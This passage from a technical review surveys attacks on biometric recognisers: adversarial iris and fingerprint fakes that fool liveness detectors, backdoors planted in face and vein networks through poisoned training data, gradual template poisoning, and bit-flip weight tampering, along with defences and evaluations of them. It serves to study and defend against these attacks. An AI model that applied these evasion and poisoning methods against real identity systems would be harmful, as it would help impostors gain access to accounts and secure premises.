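Here the loss L₁ falls as the match improves, the loss L₂ falls as the detector's score improves, and x′ is a randomly altered copy of the current image. When the mismatch is small, one step can improve both the match and the detector's score. Minimising the mismatch exactly would require knowing how each pixel's gradient changes with every other pixel, which is about 2.5 billion numbers for a 224 × 224 image. Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the effect from gradients at two neighbouring points. They report better results than earlier attacks, but they altered photographs of face fakes after capture, so the results do not show that a newly made fake would work.

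The object used to present a fake iris can itself expose the attack. Some systems check that an eye is alive by measuring how it moves. *Swap It Like Its Hot* (2024) describes earlier tests with a printed iris on an eye patch. The patch covered most of the wearer's eye and disturbed the gaze signal, so the detector caught it reliably. The paper's own attack instead overlays the victim's iris pattern on the eye-tracking images, aiming to leave the attacker's eye movements intact.

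### A printed iris with a patch on the pupil

An iris recogniser uses only the ring around the pupil, but a fake detector usually receives a crop of the eye that includes the pupil. Ogino and three colleagues at the Japanese company NEC exploited this difference by altering the iris to match another person and putting a patch on the pupil to mislead the detector.

#### Matching the victim

For the iris, they ran PGD on the responses of OSIRIS's Gabor filters, before rounding turns them into the iris code. They tested 200 pairs of different eyes as image files, on paper and on an e-paper display, and used two near-infrared cameras for the paper and display tests. The fake detector was off, and they set each recogniser's threshold to give a FAR of 0.1%. The table gives the success rates against OSIRIS, USIT (a second hand-designed program) and T-Center (a neural recogniser) for a budget of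 24 grey levels.

| How the image reached the recogniser | OSIRIS | USIT | T-Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image file | 97.5% | 86.0% | 12.0% |
| Paper, camera 1 | 86.0% | 40.0% | 3.5% |
| Paper, camera 2 | 69.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| E-paper, camera 1 | 29.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
| E-paper, camera 2 | 30.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

T-Center's rates are low partly because the attack targeted OSIRIS's filters. An attack computed on T-Center's own inner layers reached 33.5% as a file, but no more than 4.0% in any physical test. Ogino and colleagues suggest that prints and displays differ too much from the images on which T-Center was trained. A non-adversarial blend of two irises also fell, from 23.5% as a file to at most 2.5% in physical tests. T-Center may therefore reject most prints, whatever their pattern. The study gives no acceptance rate for a plain print of the victim's own iris, which would have shown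 whether it does.

The NEC team also tested whether OSIRIS itself accepts images computed on a surrogate, which Soleymani and colleagues' results had left open. They rebuilt Soleymani and colleagues' attack and gave its images to OSIRIS. With changes limited to 24 grey levels, the success rate was 93.5% both for image files and for printouts captured with the first camera.

#### Getting past the detector

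The detector was D-NetPAD, which uses the DenseNet design and, according to Ogino and colleagues, was the most accurate in the 2020 iris competition. Without a patch, it rejected every printed or displayed image. The team computed an initial patch using simulated blur, then refined it by repeatedly displaying it on e-paper, photographing it and adjusting it.

Against the original detector, refining the patch raised the attack's success rate on e-paper from 33.0% to 88.0% with the first camera. It lowered the success rate on paper from 46.0% to 17.0%, so the refined patch was partly specific to the e-paper display.

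The team then made two new versions of the detector by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on a small set of new images). Both versions received the same 400 genuine images and 400 fakes, half for training and half for testing. In one version all the fakes were ordinary, while in the other half of them carried patches. The table gives the better result of the two patches in each set-up. "Both tests" means the image passed the detector and matched the victim under OSIRIS.

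| Set-up | Passed detector tuned on ordinary fakes | Passed detector tuned on patches | Both tests, ordinary tuning | Both tests, patch tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-paper, camera 1 | 71.5% | 0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Paper, camera 1 | 68.5% | 21.0% | 58.0% | 19.5% |
| E-paper, camera 2 | 53.5% | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Paper, camera 2 | 33.5% | 1.0% | 24.0% | 0.5% |

According to the study's summary, fine-tuning cut evasion from 71.5% to 21.0%, but the first figure is for e-paper before fine-tuning and the second is for paper afterwards. The rate fell from 71.5% to zero on e-paper and from 68.5% to 21.0% on paper.

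Separating the two patterns seems to have worked. When the images were printed on paper and captured with the first camera, 86.0% matched and 68.5% passed the detector. If the two results were independent, 58.9% would pass both tests, close to the 58.0% observed. The refined patch did not fit this pattern in the same set-up, where 34.5% passed the detector but none passed both tests, and the study does not explain why.

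The team tested the fine-tuned detector on new patches, computed against it by the same method as before. These patches still fooled the ordinarily tuned detector 33.0% of the time on e-paper and 26.5% on paper with the second camera, so they were not simply failed attacks. But nobody redesigned the attack for the stronger detector, for example by moving the pattern out of the pupil. The team also considered repeated rounds of attack and retraining unrealistic, because every round needs new physical captures. The result is therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned detector resists this attack, but only weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who adapts.

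On separate test images, the patch-tuned detector made no errors on 200 genuine eyes and 400 ordinary fakes. However, all the genuine images came from an existing collection, while NEC's own cameras took the fakes. The detector could have learned to tell the cameras apart, in which case it might reject real customers at an NEC camera.

### Noise added without access to the detector

Sneh and Agarwal (2025), in *On the Robustness of Iris Presentation Attack Detectors*, tried to mislead detectors without using their scores or weights. They used an unrelated network, ResNet-50, to map the image areas that most affected that network's output, then added random noise to those areas in images of real eyes and of textured contact lenses. On LivDet-Iris 2017 images, the equal error rate of a vision transformer rose from 7.78% to 58.36%.

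A detector that guesses has an EER of 50%. With an EER above 50%, a detector is wrong more often than it is right. Suppose a detector accepts anything that scores above 0.5, and four real eyes score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 while four fakes score 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. It rejects three of the four real eyes and accepts three of the four fakes, so its EER is 75%. Reversing every decision would lower the EER to 25%. Reversing the transformer's decisions would lower its EER from 58.36% to 41.64%, which is close to 50%, so its scores on the noisy images carried only a little information.

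The same noise had very different effects on the other detectors.

| Detector | EER, clean images | EER, noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| D-NetPAD | 5.19% | 0% |
| Vision transformer | 7.78% | 58.36% |
| IPAD CNN | 15.13% | 20.75% |
| HDA-IDVC | 59.08% | 53.88% |
| BUCEA Algo1 | 5.04% | 100% |

An EER of 100% means that the detector separated the two groups perfectly but swapped their labels. D-NetPAD also separated them perfectly, and labelled them correctly. The noise may therefore have altered real eyes and lenses differently, giving the detectors a new difference to use instead of hiding the original one. In a real attack, only the attacker's image would carry the noise. The detector would also keep its old threshold, whereas an EER is calculated at the threshold that balances the errors on the altered images. The share of noisy lenses accepted at the old threshold would measure the danger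 better.

The size of the noise is also puzzling. Sneh and Agarwal multiply it by 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the original noise has a standard deviation of 1, the scaled noise has a standard deviation of about a quarter of a grey level and would mostly disappear when the image is saved. They also report an average error of 100% for a related attack on the transformer. That would require an EER of 100%, but their EERs for this attack lie between 37% and 55%.

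The results for ordinary image damage are easier to interpret. Blur alone, which an out-of-focus camera can cause without any attacker, raised the transformer's EER on the same collection to about 38%.

### Adversarial fingerprint fakes

#### Altered files at LivDet 2025

The organisers of the 2025 fingerprint liveness competition tested adversarial robustness by attacking three submitted systems without using their internal details (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026, *LivDet2025*). They trained a surrogate model, VGG19, on fingerprints from the 2015 competition and used an automatic version of PGD to alter images of fakes so that VGG19 would classify them as genuine. They then gave the altered files to the submitted systems, without making new physical fakes from them.

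The competition report lists results for seven groups of fakes. The table combines them, weighting each group by its number of images (3,479 in total). "No decision" means the software could not extract usable features, which in practice amounts to a rejection.

| System | Fakes accepted, original | Fakes accepted, altered | No decision, original | No decision, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIIOV | 30.7% | 43.2% | 0% | 0% |
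| Dermalog | 15.1% | 0.03% | 17.3% | 57.3% |
| UNIFESP | 14.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack helped against only one of the three systems. JIIOV's acceptance rate rose by 13 to 47 percentage points for four groups of fakes, stayed the same for two and fell for one. For Dermalog, the changes often damaged the image so badly that the software stopped before making a decision. UNIFESP's detector accepted fewer fakes after the attack, but its complete system also refused 99.7% of genuine comparisons.

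Orrù and colleagues attribute the differences to network design. They argue that JIIOV's transformer responds to changes much as the surrogate does, while UNIFESP combines fixed networks with a traditional classifier that responds differently. Three systems are too few to establish this, because they also differ in training data. For one group of fakes, every rate is the same before and after the attack on all three systems, so those images may not have changed. The organisers call the attacks relatively naive and expect better ones to do more damage.

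#### Making the altered fingerprint

Researchers at the universities of Cagliari and Naples have turned altered fingerprint images into physical fakes. A fingerprint matcher compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. Stronger alterations are more likely to survive fabrication, but also more likely to destroy the minutiae.

*Fingerprint Presentation Attacks* (Casula, Galli and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least 99% of the altered images, tested as digital files, fooled the detector used to compute them. *Fingerprint Adversarial Presentation Attack in the Physical Domain* (Casula, Orru' and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier physical test in which a fake passed the detector about 28% of the time on a single try, and about 100% of the time if the attacker had ten tries. The two experiments used different versions of the attack, so the drop from 99% to 28% is only a rough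 guide to how much fabrication lowers the success rate.

The most detailed test is in *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach* (Casula, Orrù and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with images of 248 latex fakes that their detector had correctly rejected, and computed changes intended to make it accept them. They changed only the fingerprint itself, because the detector often reacted to dirt in the background and changes made there vanished in the physical copy. They made physical fakes only from the images that succeeded as files, and scanned each fake ten times with slightly different pressure and position. As a control, they also remade the fakes without any computed changes. The detector scored almost all of these close to zero, so fabrication alone doesn't explain the successes.

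When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the best version of the attack passed both the detector and the matcher in 2.82% of single tries. With ten tries per fake, more than half of the attacks passed the detector and more than 40% passed both. These rates must use different denominators, because ten tries at 2.82% each can succeed for at most 28.2% of the fakes. The single-try rate probably includes images that failed in digital form and were never made into fakes.

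The team then tried the same fakes on eight systems from the 2019 and 2021 competitions. The attack was designed without assuming any knowledge of them. In the worst result, a 2021 system accepted 93.09% of one set of fakes as genuine fingers. Only 37.09% also matched the victim, so more than half of the fakes that fooled the detector still failed the identity check. Ordinary fabrication faults may explain some of these failures. A stricter detector threshold would not solve the problem, because many fakes scored as high as real fingers.

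The team at Naples has also used altered fingerprints for defence. They trained a detector on ordinary images, then retrained it with adversarial versions of both real and fake fingerprints, keeping the original labels. The detector came first among 23 entries in one part of the 2021 fingerprint competition. This suggests that the extra training helps with unfamiliar physical fakes, but the competition did not test the detector against new adversarial images.

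### What is lost between the file and the sensor

Printing and display remove fine detail. In NEC's experiment, the success rate against OSIRIS fell from 97.5% with a digital file to 86.0% with a paper print at 600 dots per inch and 29.5% with an e-paper screen at 207 dots per inch. Paper and e-paper also differ in other ways, so resolution may not explain the whole gap between them.

Changing the camera also lowered the success rate of attacks printed on paper, from 86.0% to 69.0%, although the team had not tuned the iris pattern to either camera. The new set-up also had a different lens, and neither the NEC nor the Cagliari experiments measured the effect of lighting separately. Under infrared light, the camera records how much of that light the surface reflects, which may not match the grey levels in the file.

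Alignment can make an attack fail even before the image is printed. Ogino and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD on T-Center's final embedding, using the unwrapped iris. When the software converted the rectangular unwrapped image back into a ring, it averaged neighbouring pixels and cancelled most of the attack's fine changes. At most 1% of these attacks succeeded, even when the images stayed digital.

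*AdvGen* (2023), an attack on face detectors, trains a generator to imitate the effects of printing and replay in order to compensate for such losses. An attacker can also try again, because position and pressure vary each time. If the 28% success rate of the early fingerprint fakes applied independently to each try, an attacker would beat the detector within three tries 63% of the time, and within ten tries 96% of the time.

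## Poisoned training data, hidden triggers and altered weights

Most of the attacks described so far leave the system unchanged, but an attacker can also alter it in advance so that a simple object or even the attacker's own finger later gets them accepted. They can do this through the training images, automatic updates of a stored template, or the weights of the trained network. The experiments on all three methods come from face recognition, so their success rates do not carry over directly to veins or irises.

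### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

A backdoor makes a network respond to a trigger, such as a small patch, but otherwise work normally. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 training images. An attacker picks 500 that show many different people, adds the same patch to each, and labels them all as person 17. During training, the network can reduce its loss on these images only by treating the patch as a sign of person 17. It still learns to recognise everyone else from their ordinary features, so a test on clean images reveals nothing unusual.

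The trigger can also be a faint pattern over the whole image. Each affected pixel then becomes

new value = α · trigger value + (1 − α) · original value

With α = 1 the trigger covers the image completely. With α = 0.3, a trigger value of 200 over an original value of 100 gives 130.

A developer who checks the labels by eye could notice 500 wrong ones. The attacker can avoid this by adding the trigger only to images of person 17, which keep their correct labels. The network is less likely to learn the trigger in this "clean-label" version, because it can recognise person 17 without it.

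### Why recognisers are harder to backdoor than classifiers

Suppose a supplier trains a finger-vein network on 500 fingers, and poisoned images train it to label any image containing a certain patch as finger 17. The supplier then removes the layer that assigns the 500 labels, and a bank enrols its own customers. The patch still moves an embedding towards the region that finger 17 occupied during training, but no customer has a template there, so an attacker who uses the patch matches nobody.

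Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoor methods designed for classifiers with fixed labels perform poorly on recognisers that have to handle new people. They propose a training loss that helps the network learn the backdoor. An attacker who uses it has to control the training procedure as well as some of the images, as a dishonest model supplier would.

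An attacker could instead try to get both the impostor and the victim into the training set. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, trained 240 face recognisers this way, each with a different impostor-victim pair drawn from 16 people. A checkerboard patch on the impostor's cheek was supposed to make the network mistake the impostor for the victim. Unnervik counted an attack as successful only if four rates all reached 80%: accuracy on clean images overall, accuracy on the impostor without the patch, accuracy on the victim, and the share of patched impostor images labelled as the victim.

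About 39% of the 240 attempts met all four conditions. In many of the others, the model either failed to learn the backdoor or stopped recognising the impostor or the victim, which somebody might notice. Success rates ranged from 0% to 73% depending on the victim. Trigger size also made a large difference in a separate test, where 10 of 12 attempts succeeded with medium-sized triggers but only 1 of 8 with small ones.

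These figures may still overstate the attacks' success. Unnervik used the angular margin loss, as real recognisers do, but he scored each attack by the training labels, which poorly predict whether an image would pass a verification threshold.

### Using an accomplice

In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that works on people who were not in the training data. Poisoned images train the model to map anyone wearing the trigger to one region of the embedding space. An accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, which puts their template in that region. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the accomplice.

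The attack therefore lets any number of people use one accomplice's access, while the records show only the accomplice's name. That would matter at a border or a secure building, but it would not let an attacker impersonate an unsuspecting bank customer and take their money.

Le Roux and colleagues also tried to make the trigger match many ordinary customers, like a wolf sample, which would remove the need for an accomplice. This version succeeded at most 15.2% of the time, and the highest rates came from networks that had learned their ordinary task least well. With an accomplice, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on five network designs using only relabelled images, with no change to the training loss. A malicious image contributor could therefore plant the backdoor without access to the training procedure.

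#### How many images the attacker needs

Le Roux and colleagues reduced the share of poisoned images in one recogniser's training set step by step. The attack still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on all seven test collections when 0.05% of the images were poisoned, but at most 4.2% of the time when 0.01% were.

They attribute the sudden drop to training in batches, with the network's weights adjusted after every 1,024 images. When 0.05% of the images are poisoned, about every second batch contains one. At 0.01%, only about one batch in ten does, and the clean batches in between seem to undo what the network learned about the trigger.

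This threshold may not apply to vein collections, which are far smaller than the face collections used for training. SDUMLA-HMT has 3,816 finger-vein images, so 0.05% would be about two images. That may be too few for a network to learn a trigger, although it would process them many times.

### One altered model in a complete system

A face recognition system usually contains three networks. One finds the face and its landmarks, such as the eyes, another checks for fakes, and the third computes the embedding. Le Roux and colleagues planted a backdoor in one network at a time and ran 15 attack scenarios through 20 combinations of networks. They multiplied three rates to get the overall result:

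success = share of faces found × share accepted as genuine × share of pairs that match

For a recogniser whose trigger is a small patch, this gives 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or about 19.8%. The table shows one of the 20 combinations. The "wave" is a faint striped pattern over the whole face, and the "tuned patch" is a patch computed to activate one unit in the network.

| Network with the backdoor | Trigger | Face found | Accepted as genuine | Match | Overall |
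|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face finder | Wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Fake detector | Wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Fake detector | Tuned patch | 99.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Recogniser | Wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Recogniser | Patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| None | Adversarial mask | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The recogniser was not the best target. In the first row, the poisoned face finder puts the landmarks in the wrong places, so the software rotates the face before passing it on. The other two networks have no backdoor, but they were not trained on such distorted faces, so the fake detector accepts almost all of them and the recogniser gives different people similar embeddings.

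In the second row, the unaltered recogniser matches 89.6% of pairs of different people who both carry the wave, because the pattern itself makes their faces similar enough. The attack in the last row needs no poisoned training. An accomplice enrols wearing a mask computed to dominate the embedding, and others later wear the same mask. This was slightly more successful than the patch backdoor in the recogniser, which means much of the danger comes from letting somebody enrol with an unusual object on their face. A human check at enrolment would stop a conspicuous mask, though perhaps not a faint pattern.

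A fake-face detector without a backdoor also provided some protection, accepting only about a fifth of the live faces with a patch. The formula includes this check only once, although both the accomplice and the attacker have to pass it, so the formula fits best if the accomplice can keep trying at enrolment.

Le Roux and colleagues also added an image-quality check before the fake detector. The patch attack's overall success rate was then 51.3%, compared with 19.8% without the check. An extra filter cannot let more faces through, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, and the result is weak evidence about whether quality checks help.

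#### Triggers in front of a real camera

The results in the table come from triggers added to image files. For a physical test, Le Roux and colleagues trained a recogniser to respond to a beige sticky note. Ten people held the note in front of a camera on two days. About 70% of pairs from the same day got through the whole system, but only about 20% of pairs from different days did. A change in lighting probably explains much of the drop. Covering two sides of the note or drawing on it also made the trigger fail.

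A printed pattern that the poisoned face detector identified as a face was more reliable. When the accomplice and attacker used the same print, the system was in effect comparing two images of that print, and the overall success rate was above 95%.

A trigger for a finger-vein system would have to appear in an infrared image taken through the finger, then survive cropping and brightness correction. A trigger for an iris system would have to lie within the ring around the pupil, or affect the segmentation before the software discards the rest of the eye. Both systems leave less room for a trigger than face recognition does, but an attacker can control the position of a finger or contact lens quite precisely.

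### Poisoning the fake detector invisibly

To backdoor fake detectors, Le Roux and colleagues put a visible trigger on 10% of the training images and relabelled fakes as genuine. When tested on their own, the networks accepted 99.9% to 100% of fakes with the trigger.

In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to hide the poison from anyone inspecting the images. They chose one picture of a fake, such as a face on a screen, and used a neural network to embed its features in images of living people. The altered images looked almost unchanged and kept their correct label, "live". A detector trained on them may learn to associate the hidden features with living faces and then accept the chosen fake.

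The average error in the next table is the mean of APCER, the detector's error rate on fakes, and BPCER, its error rate on genuine faces. STDN and PatchNet are neural networks that detect fakes, and SiW and OULU-NPU are face datasets.

| Detector and collection | Share of poisoned data | Average error before | Average error after | Chosen fake accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
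| PatchNet, SiW | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

The attack needs so many images that only someone who supplies most of the data, or can replace it, could carry it out. Iwamatsu and colleagues describe the detector's ordinary accuracy as almost unchanged in the first case, but its average error rose by half, which a developer with a comparable clean detector could notice. The PatchNet result on SiW is more worrying because the error rate fell slightly while the backdoor worked every time.

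### Training shared between institutions

Vein images are sensitive, and banks or hospitals may be unable to pool them. In federated training, each institution trains a copy of the network on its own images and sends only the weights to a central server, which combines them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FedHSFV*, describe such a system for finger veins. In its first stage, the server takes a plain average:

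new weight = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) / K

where K is the number of institutions. This protects the images, but it also prevents the server from inspecting them for triggers. A dishonest participant can poison its own images or simply send false weights. Suppose five of six institutions send 0.20 for a certain weight, and the sixth wants the average to be 0.30. It sends 0.80, because (5 × 0.20 + 0.80) / 6 = 0.30.

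The server could take the median instead, which would remain 0.20. But honest institutions' weights also differ because their sensors and lighting do, and a strict filter would discard some of those differences. To improve accuracy, the second stage of FedHSFV gives more influence to institutions whose sensor-specific corrections are similar. A dishonest participant might therefore gain influence over another institution by imitating that institution's corrections.

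### Removing poisoned identities during training

Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a network trained from scratch usually learns a trigger faster than it learns a real person's face, because a fixed patch is a much simpler feature. They turned this into a defence called Early Identity Pruning:

1. The network trains on the first 500 batches as usual.
2. The software calculates how often the network has correctly recognised each person.
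3. It removes the person with the highest accuracy from the training set.
4. It repeats the check every 500 batches until it has removed ten people.

The defence removed the poisoned identity early in training for all five network designs, and the attack's success rate then fell to zero by batch 3,000. The defence also removed nine people whose data was not poisoned, but this made little difference to accuracy because the training set contained thousands of people.

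The defence has not been tested against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker might spread the trigger over more than ten identities, or use one that the network learns slowly. The defence may also work less well when developers retrain a finished recogniser, because the network already recognises many honest people at the first check. Le Roux and colleagues made their own backdoored recognisers by retraining clean ones. They also recommend training on many people and limiting the number of images of each, so that no single identity can supply enough poisoned images. This is harder for veins than for faces, because a vein collection may contain only a few hundred fingers.

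### Moving a template step by step

Some systems automatically update a user's template to follow gradual changes in appearance, adding the embedding of each image they accept to the stored ones. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, showed how an attacker can use these updates to make the system accept their own face alongside the victim's, without touching the database or the training data.

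In a simplified one-dimensional example, the victim's ten stored embeddings all lie at 0, and the system accepts anything within 1.0 of their average. The embedding of the attacker's own face lies at 1.2, so the system rejects it. The attacker then presents altered versions of the face, each just close enough to be accepted.

| Step | Position of the accepted sample | New average | Attacker's distance from it |
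|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1.20 |
| First sample | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Second sample | 1.09 | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| Third sample | 1.17 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

After three samples, the system accepts the attacker's unaltered face. The system still accepts the victim, who is now 0.25 from the average, so the victim has no reason to report a problem. If the system compares each new image with the nearest stored sample instead of the average, one sample is enough, because the attacker is 0.20 from the sample at 1.00.

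#### The attack on face recognisers

Lovisotto and colleagues produced the altered versions by computing colours for the frame of a pair of glasses. The first version hardly affects the attacker's embedding, and later ones move it closer to the victim's. The attacker needs one photograph of the victim but does not know the stored template, so they practise on other people's images to estimate which version the system will accept. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, this estimate was right in at least 79% of cases.

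Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, with ten enrolment images for each victim. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the images showing the attacker without glasses. The table gives the results for one recogniser, FaceNet.

| How the system compares a new image | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
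|---|---|---|---|
| With the average | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| With an average that favours recent samples | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| With the nearest sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| With a learned boundary around the samples | 6% | 35% | 81% |

The victims' false rejection rate barely changed, partly because the system kept all its old samples. In an earlier study, the system discarded old samples and soon began to reject the victim's own images. The victim would probably then have enrolled again, which would have removed the attacker.

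When Lovisotto and colleagues computed the glasses on a different network from the target, the attack succeeded in about 15% of cases, ranging from 5% to 30%. Most failures occurred because the system never accepted any of the glasses. Even in this test, the attacker had some help, because they could practise on the target system with other people's templates.

The glasses were only added digitally to image files. A real pair would have to produce the right embedding in varying light and at different angles, and get past any system that detects fakes. To attack a vein or iris system, the attacker would need something like the glasses that can shift the embedding gradually, and an image of the victim's pattern, which is much harder to get than a photograph of a face.

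#### Detecting the drift

Poisoned samples all pull the template towards the attacker, whereas honest changes usually vary in direction. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore measure the direction from each new sample to the template's average c, and compare two successive directions:

d₁ = c − x₁, d₂ = c − x₂

similarity = cos(d₁, d₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the embeddings of the two samples. If the average is at (0, 0), two clean samples at (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3) have a similarity of 0. Two poisoned samples at (0.90, 0.10) and (0.95, 0.20) have a similarity of 0.995, so the system removes the poisoned samples from the template.

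Honest changes can also have a consistent direction. Someone who grows a beard or starts wearing glasses produces a series of samples that differ from the template in the same way. Lovisotto and colleagues measured this cost on more than 1.1 million legitimate updates. The detector's equal error rates for FaceNet were:

| Source of the honest change | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Viewing angle | 6.3% |
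| Age | 6.8% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% |
| All together | 7.7% |

At the threshold for all changes together, the detector would reject about one in thirteen legitimate updates. The rejection rate would be highest for glasses, when the template may most need updating. Because attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms in everyday use would be false. But a rejected update does little harm, since the user has already been let in.

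In return, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injected sample, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's ordinary images. But it compares only consecutive samples, so an attacker who waits for the victim to log in between injections would break up the suspicious pairs. Lovisotto and colleagues did not test this.

Designers can also make updates harder to trigger. In the one-dimensional example, the system could accept users within 1.0 of the average but add only samples within 0.5 to the template. The attacker would then need six samples instead of three. Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, requires a PIN or password before it updates a template. An attacker without either can't change the template this way, but users lose some convenience.

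### Changing weights in a finished model

An attacker who can write to the model file can replace the whole network with a backdoored one. A digital signature on the file helps against this if the software checks it and the supplier who signed the file is honest. But the computer copies the weights into memory before using them, and checking the file's signature won't detect a change made there.

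Bit-flip attacks change a model's weights while they are held in memory. On some memory chips, a program that reads certain rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine and get the right weight into a vulnerable memory location, so access to the sensor alone is not enough.

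The effect depends on which bit changes. In the usual 32-bit format, one bit gives a number's sign, eight give its exponent and 23 its fraction. For example, the weight 0.75 is stored as 1.5 × 2⁻¹. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent changes the weight to 1.5. Flipping the highest changes it to about 2.6 × 10³⁸, which would make the network useless. That may be what a saboteur wants, but an impostor needs the network to keep working.

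In principle, one flip can be enough for a backdoor. Suppose the weight of 0.75 multiplies a feature to give one number in the embedding. The feature is 0.1 for ordinary images, but a computed trigger raises it to 1. The remaining numbers have a combined length of 1 and point in unrelated directions for two strangers. The cosine similarity between the strangers is then:

| Images compared | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1.5 |
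|---|---|---|
| Neither has the trigger | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both have the trigger | 0.36 | 0.69 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the flipped weight makes two strangers match if both use the trigger, and changes almost nothing otherwise. As with poisoned training images, the attacker still needs an accomplice to enrol with the trigger. In a classifier, the flipped weight could raise the score of a chosen label directly, so an attack that works on a classifier may not work as well on a recogniser.

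The trigger may also be fragile. Le Roux and colleagues tested a "tuned patch" that was similarly designed to excite one unit in a network. It fooled the detector of fakes every time when that detector was tested alone, but only 0.2% of attempts got through the complete system, probably because aligning the face damaged the pattern.

Many devices store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which limits but does not eliminate the damage from one flipped bit. For example, flipping the top bit of 5 gives −123. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and software can detect changes by regularly recomputing a checksum of the weights. Hardware that isolates the model makes the weights harder to reach.

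### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A developer who receives a trained network usually doesn't know the trigger, so testing it on ordinary images is of little use. Unnervik tried two approaches, one based on the network's weights and the other on its output.

#### Comparing the weights with those of clean networks

The first method assumes that the buyer knows the network's design and has its original training images. The buyer trains many clean networks, then fits a statistical model to their weights in one layer. If the supplied network's weights in that layer are too improbable under the model, the buyer treats the network as backdoored.

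Unnervik first tested this on FaceNet with 30 clean and 22 backdoored networks. He fitted the statistical model to 18 of the clean networks, and the method perfectly separated the other 12 from the backdoored ones. This was an easy case because all the networks started from the same weights and further training changed only the last layers, so the backdoor had to be in those layers.

In a harder test, Unnervik used the angular margin loss and also retrained an earlier layer. He trained 193 clean networks and 60 backdoored ones, and the backdoor worked in 18 of the 60. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen clean network looks more normal than a randomly chosen backdoored one, so guessing would give 0.50. The earlier layer gave 0.78, and the layer that produces the embedding gave 0.55 or 0.57, depending on how he arranged its weights. He suspects that the backdoor spreads out as training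 changes more layers.

The method is a poor check on a purchased recogniser, because a buyer who has the original images and can train more than a hundred networks could use one of those networks instead.

#### Running two networks side by side

The second method, model pairing, looks for disagreement between two networks during use. Their embeddings are not directly comparable, because each network arranges people in its own way. Unnervik therefore trained a simple translation from one to the other:

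e′ = We + c

where e is the first network's embedding, and the table of numbers W and the list c come from training. The system gives both networks the same image, then computes the cosine similarity between e′ and the second network's embedding. If a trigger makes one network report the victim while the other still reports the impostor, the similarity falls and the system raises an alarm.

Training the translation needed only about 13,000 unlabelled faces and took seconds. Unnervik tested FaceNet, with and without a backdoor, paired with a smaller network from the InsightFace project. In most cases, images with the trigger scored clearly lower when FaceNet had the backdoor.

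A patch can also cause disagreement by hiding part of the face. Pairs without a backdoor flagged 0% to 4.2% of patched images when the threshold was set to flag 1% of clean images, and 13.3% to 31.1% when it was set to flag 5%. An alarm shows that the two networks disagree about an image, but not which network is at fault or whether either has a backdoor.

Model pairing requires no knowledge of the trigger, and neither network has to be clean as long as they do not share the same backdoor. Networks bought from two suppliers may still share one if both were built from the same public weights, and vein researchers often start from networks trained on ImageNet. The method detects a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it cannot certify that a model is clean before deployment. But because it runs continuously, it could also reveal a backdoor planted in memory after installation.

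Unnervik's tests used backdoors that make a network mistake one particular person for another. Le Roux and colleagues expect model pairing to work against backdoors that rely on an accomplice too, but did not test this. Pairing should raise an alarm when only one of the two networks reacts to the trigger. It may fail against patterns such as the wave or the adversarial mask, which can make strangers match even in a network without a backdoor, because such patterns could mislead both networks in the same way.

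## Training the recogniser to resist perturbed images

In adversarial training, the software repeatedly computes small image changes that mislead the network, then trains it to give the right answer on the altered images, called adversarial examples. The finished recogniser needs no extra hardware and runs as fast as before.

### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the most damaging change that the budget allows:

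minimise over w the average over i of [ maximum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

Here w stands for the weights of the network f, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its correct label and δᵢ is the change to the image's pixels. The attacker chooses δᵢ to maximise the loss, and the developer chooses w to minimise the resulting loss.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the software approximates it with a few steps of PGD. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of face recognisers, allowed changes of up to 8 grey levels and used nine steps of one level each. One training step then works as follows:

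1. The software takes a batch of training images with their labels.
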